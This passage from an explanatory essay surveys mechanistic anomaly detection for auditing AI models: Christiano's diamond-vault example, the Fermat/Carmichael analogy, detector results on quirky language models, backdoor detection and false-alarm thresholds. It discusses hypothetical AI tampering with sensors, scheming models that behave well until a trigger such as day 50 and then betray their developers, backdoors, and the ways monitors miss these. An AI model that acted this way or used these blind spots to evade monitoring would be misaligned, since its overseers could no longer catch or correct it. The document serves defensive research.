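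The strategy may not form its own group inside the model either. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, copying a label and recalling one shared almost the whole second layer of a small transformer. Solving a task and pleasing a grader could share far more, since both require understanding the task. An audit that groups inputs by attribution scores might then put both in the same group.

Of the lessons from the small tasks, test design transfers best to audits. Singh and colleagues swapped the labels in a prompt so that two strategies would give different answers, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did something similar for entity binding. An auditor could likewise choose tasks on which the grader is known to be wrong, instead of relying on a random sample to include them. The auditor would need a specific suspicion to test, but not a list of everything else the model does.

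The number of strategies found in small tasks is much less likely to carry over. In those tasks, researchers knew the right answers and chose the variants themselves, and in modular addition they could test every possible input. Finding two strategies for copying a label is weak evidence of how many a large model might use on a long programming job.

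## Can an audit detect an unusual mechanism without listing the usual ones?

An auditor who can't list a model's strategies might still notice when the model departs from them. In mechanistic anomaly detection, auditors collect inputs on which they have checked that the model behaves well. A program then flags any new output that the model produced for a different kind of reason than on those inputs. The auditors don't have to describe the usual reasons or guess what a bad one would look like.

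### The diamond in the vault

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety theory nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the idea with an example. A diamond sits in a vault with several cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show. On every trusted input, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear, but a thief may have swapped it for a fake between two frames of video or tampered with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in every case, so the auditor can't use the output to tell the cases apart.

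Christiano's plan starts with an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts this pattern on the trusted inputs. The explanation might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond, the arrangement is not stable, so the explanation doesn't cover the prediction and the method flags it.

Let f(x) measure the behaviour of interest, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will look safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the method should determine how much of f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons account for. It should flag x* if and only if the model handles it in an unusual way, regardless of how unusual x* itself looks.

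ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows the explanation to be as large and as incomprehensible as the network, because only an algorithm has to use it.

The plan avoids a human-readable list, but it still assumes that mechanisms are distinct. Tampering has to differ from the normal reason by more than the normal cases differ from one another. Christiano makes the same assumption about a model that behaves well in training only so that it can betray its developers later. He hopes that different mechanisms produce the good and bad behaviour, even though both involve the same parts of the model.

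### Dropping parts of the explanation

A large model probably has many reasons for predicting that the diamond will look safe. In the simplest case, the reasons are separate and each accounts for some share of the trusted cases. The auditor doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that the bad ones together account for less than a small share ε. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases is "plausibly good". For each new input, the method looks for a plausibly good set that fails to explain it, and flags the input if it finds one.

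Here is an invented example with ε = 0.1%.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted cases | Can a plausibly good set leave this out? | New input that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% | No | Passes |
| A lock stops the thief | 29.95% | No | Passes |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.05% | Yes | Flagged |

For more realistic explanations, Christiano replaces sets of reasons with sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignore others. He requires that choosing a sub-explanation be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can label each case good or bad independently. Such a classifier could accept every trusted case and reject any new one, so the method would flag every new case.

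This condition suits separate modes or a blend of a few mechanisms, because both have natural terms to keep or drop, while a continuous family has none.

### Primes and Carmichael numbers

There might also be no practical way to tell which of two different mechanisms produced a given output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) explores this possibility with an example from number theory.

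Fermat's test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a below n and passes n if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most values of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself. The Carmichael number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

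Someone who defined primes as the numbers that pass Fermat's test would rarely be wrong about random numbers. But if they searched for a multiple of 3 above 3 that passed for every base a, they would find only Carmichael numbers. Similarly, tampering may be rare among random actions but common among the actions a planner selects because they make the diamond look safe with little effort.

A stronger test, Rabin–Miller, exposes 561 by repeatedly halving the exponent. In the following lines, ≡ means that two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 561:

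2⁵⁶⁰ ≡ 1

2²⁸⁰ ≡ 1

2¹⁴⁰ ≡ 67

67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1 ≡ 1

If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560 (which is equivalent to −1). Since 67 is another square root of 1, 561 can't be prime. Only 10 of the 560 possible values of a fail to expose it in this way.

In the example, two different causes are indistinguishable on one test, but a slightly different calculation separates them with little computation. The example is therefore consistent with the conjecture ARC hoped to prove, that an efficient method exists for telling apart any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. Christiano knew of no counterexample, but he put the chance that some formal version of the conjecture is true, and strong enough to rule out tampering, at only about 20%.

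One reason for doubt is that nothing in Fermat's test shows how to strengthen it, and mathematicians found the stronger test only in the 1970s. Training could likewise produce a model that predicts what the cameras will show but provides no way to detect tampering. Christiano argues that interpretability would not help if no efficient method of detecting tampering existed. Developers would then have to rely on some other property of tampering, for example by making it harder to fool the sensors than to do the task honestly.

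Mike Winer explains in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, methods that examine only its finished weights would fail. ARC therefore plans to watch structure form during training.

### Experiments with quirky models

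Researchers have tested simple versions of anomaly detection on "quirky" language models, which are trained to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a fallible rule when it names Bob. A detector learns the model's typical internal activity on Alice's questions and then has to flag Bob's.

In the first experiments by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a detector could succeed just by identifying the name in the prompt. The researchers therefore used many Alice-like and Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names that were not in the training data. They also trained the detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. On the model Mistral 7B, the best detector that used only trusted data now scored 0.87. One that also analysed the unlabelled test questions as a batch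 scored 0.94.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, added a second model and more detectors. Each detector combines a set of features with a scoring rule. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point x lies from the trusted average μ, in units that allow for how the trusted data vary:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted data. The local outlier factor checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours do. Quantum entropy, which needs the batch of test data, looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. The table gives average AUROCs over all tasks.

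| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution scores | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Number of active features never seen in trusted data | not tested | 0.74 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task was almost perfect for both models. On questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. On sentiment classification, they averaged 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama.

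Using several detectors would add little protection, because they tended to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on the same activations had a correlation of 0.97. Mahalanobis distance had a lower correlation, 0.60, with a detector based on attribution scores, but simply combining activations and attribution scores did not improve performance.

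The most encouraging result is that quantum entropy still scored 0.93 for Mistral on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer. These questions are like the vault, where different causes lead to the same picture. But the model has to represent which kind of name it has read in order to choose a rule, and the detector may only be detecting that representation. A naturally occurring fault may have no such clear cue.

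Mahalanobis distance can also flag an answer just because the question is hard. In one middle layer of Mistral, EleutherAI found that the main direction of variation on the population questions separated Alice from Bob, and the second separated the easy trusted questions from the hard test ones. Mahalanobis distance counts both. If the two directions are independent, a correct answer four standard deviations out because the question is hard looks more anomalous than a Bob answer three standard deviations out.

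A newer method doesn't use activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the loss changes on a new input and on trusted ones. If inputs depend on the same mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation between the loss changes on the new input and those on the trusted inputs suggests an anomaly.

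The main tests of this method used backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training to make a model misbehave. On image models, the method scored 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was consistently above 0.98, even when the attacker had disguised the activations.

Keenan and colleagues explain this success by arguing that a stealthy mechanism has to use weights that barely affect normal behaviour, because otherwise it would noticeably reduce normal accuracy. This argument applies better to a backdoor than to a strategy that shares most of its parts with legitimate behaviour. For images, the method worked best when it averaged the correlations within each labelled class and took the highest average, so the labels partly served as a list of the usual mechanisms.

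### New combinations of familiar parts

Auditing is harder when a network combines many small mechanisms. If each input uses a new subset of familiar mechanisms, a detector for new mechanisms will flag nothing, while a detector for new combinations will flag every input.

The network in the earlier example uses 20 of its 1,000 mechanisms, chosen at random, on each input. The table shows what share of new, ordinary inputs to this network a detector would flag under each of three rules.

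| The detector flags an input if it contains | 10,000 trusted inputs | 30,000 trusted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism never seen before | 0% | 0% |
| A pair never seen together | 99% | 0.2% |
| A group of three never seen together | 100% | 100% |

The middle rule goes from being almost useless to flagging almost nothing when the trusted set triples in size, even though the network is the same. The change would be less extreme in a real network, where the combinations aren't random, but the auditor would still have to choose a rule.

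The sparse autoencoder detector in the quirky experiments follows the first rule, since it counts only features that were never active on trusted inputs. It scored close to 1 on some arithmetic tasks, so Bob's rule must have activated new features there. The detector would count zero new features in a harmful combination of familiar ones.

Christiano's method has the same problem. If N reasons each account for an equal share of the trusted cases, a plausibly good set can leave out any one of them when 1/N is at most ε. With ε = 0.1%, the method would raise no false alarms on a model with 999 equally common reasons, but it would raise one on every input to a model with 1,000.

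His example has a billion equally important reasons and an ε of one in a billion. He considers such false alarms manageable, either by making ε smaller or by having the AI choose plans whose reasons are as varied as the normal ones. But ε can't be smaller than the share of bad cases that might have slipped into the trusted data. If people checked a million random cases and found no tampering, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in a million cases had been tampered with, so a harmless reason rarer than that could still trigger a flag.

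In an interview with Filan (2023), the ARC researcher Mark Xu described a simpler scheme for when new inputs keep coming from the same source. It still requires a list of the usual mechanisms, but a program keeps the list. The program records every mechanism seen in training and flags everything else, and people add any flagged mechanism that turns out to be harmless. Xu estimated a false-alarm rate of about one in a million for a million trusted inputs. That is reasonable for a single rare mechanism, but the combined rate for many rare mechanisms can be much higher. By the Good–Turing estimate, if 100,000 mechanisms each appeared exactly once in the million inputs, about 10% of new inputs would use an unrecorded one.

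Xu recognised that "the world is combinatorially vast", so in some sense every input is new, but he hoped that models apply the same general reasoning to new cases. An audit should not flag a model for adding larger numbers than it has seen before if it uses the algorithm it learned in training. This works if the model has one algorithm for addition. But if it relies on thousands of narrow rules, as Llama3-8B seems to, larger numbers may activate rules that no trusted input used.

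### Choosing a threshold

When the computation changes smoothly from input to input, there is no natural point at which it becomes anomalous, so someone has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. The next table shows this trade-off for AUROCs in the range of the experiments, assuming normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width.

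| AUROC | Anomalies caught if 1% of normal outputs raise alarms | Normal outputs that raise alarms if the detector catches 95% of anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 8% | 77% |
| 0.87 | 23% | 52% |
| 0.94 | 45% | 29% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 10% |

False alarms are a bigger problem when anomalies are rare. If a service handles a million requests a day and 100 of the outputs are anomalous, the detector in the last row could catch 72 of them while raising about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. That might be acceptable if a slower check that takes more compute could examine every flagged output, but not if people had to examine them.

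EleutherAI points out that a batch of test data helps most when there are only a few kinds of anomaly, because the detector then has many examples of each. Bob has only one faulty rule per task. If every anomaly were different in kind, the batch methods could lose their advantage.

### Good behaviour for new reasons

A detector can also flag good behaviour because it is new. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, and the AI then stops its first thief with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the method may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering.

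Christiano suggests using two sensors to tell these cases apart. In Xu's example, a camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would report one 25% of the time, but on the trusted inputs both do 50% of the time, because the same diamond causes both readings. A clever defence also works through this common cause. Tampering, however, has to fool each sensor separately, and the explanation of the trusted data can leave out the rare cases in which both go wrong at once. The method therefore looks for a sub-explanation that accounts for each reading on the new input but not for their agreement, and flags the input if it finds one.

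In posts linked from ARC's blog, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi doubts that any boundary would count tampering as anomalous but accept unfamiliar, legitimate defences. He expects false alarms even when a thief just uses a different kind of drill. The two-sensor idea can also raise false alarms. One version deletes some of the AI's actions and checks whether the sensors then contradict each other, as they would if the AI had tampered with only one. But if a thief is attacking both sensors and the AI is honestly defending them, deleting half of the defence also makes the sensors disagree.

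Matolcsi also objects that a scheming model's good behaviour in training and its later betrayal might come from the same mechanism, if it had always done whatever would gain it power in the long run. Xu answered a similar objection from Filan by saying that the explanation has to be more detailed. Suppose a model checks every day whether it is day 50 yet, and plans to attack when it is. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the fact that the answer was always no. On day 50 the answer changes and the explanation fails. However, Xu acknowledged that requiring this much detail could also flag a model just for seeing a new year in the date.

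ARC's more recent work mostly doesn't address these objections. Winer writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan that is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now concentrates on analysing a model's weights, instead of sampling its outputs, to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate. This approach could help with strategies too rare to appear in any sample, and it wouldn't require anyone to judge whether a particular output was anomalous.

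So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks contain structure that random ones lack, and Winer says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, estimates that it has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still believes explanations could help developers reward good results only when they come about for the right reasons. ARC has done little recent work on this because he expects finding explanations to be harder than using them.
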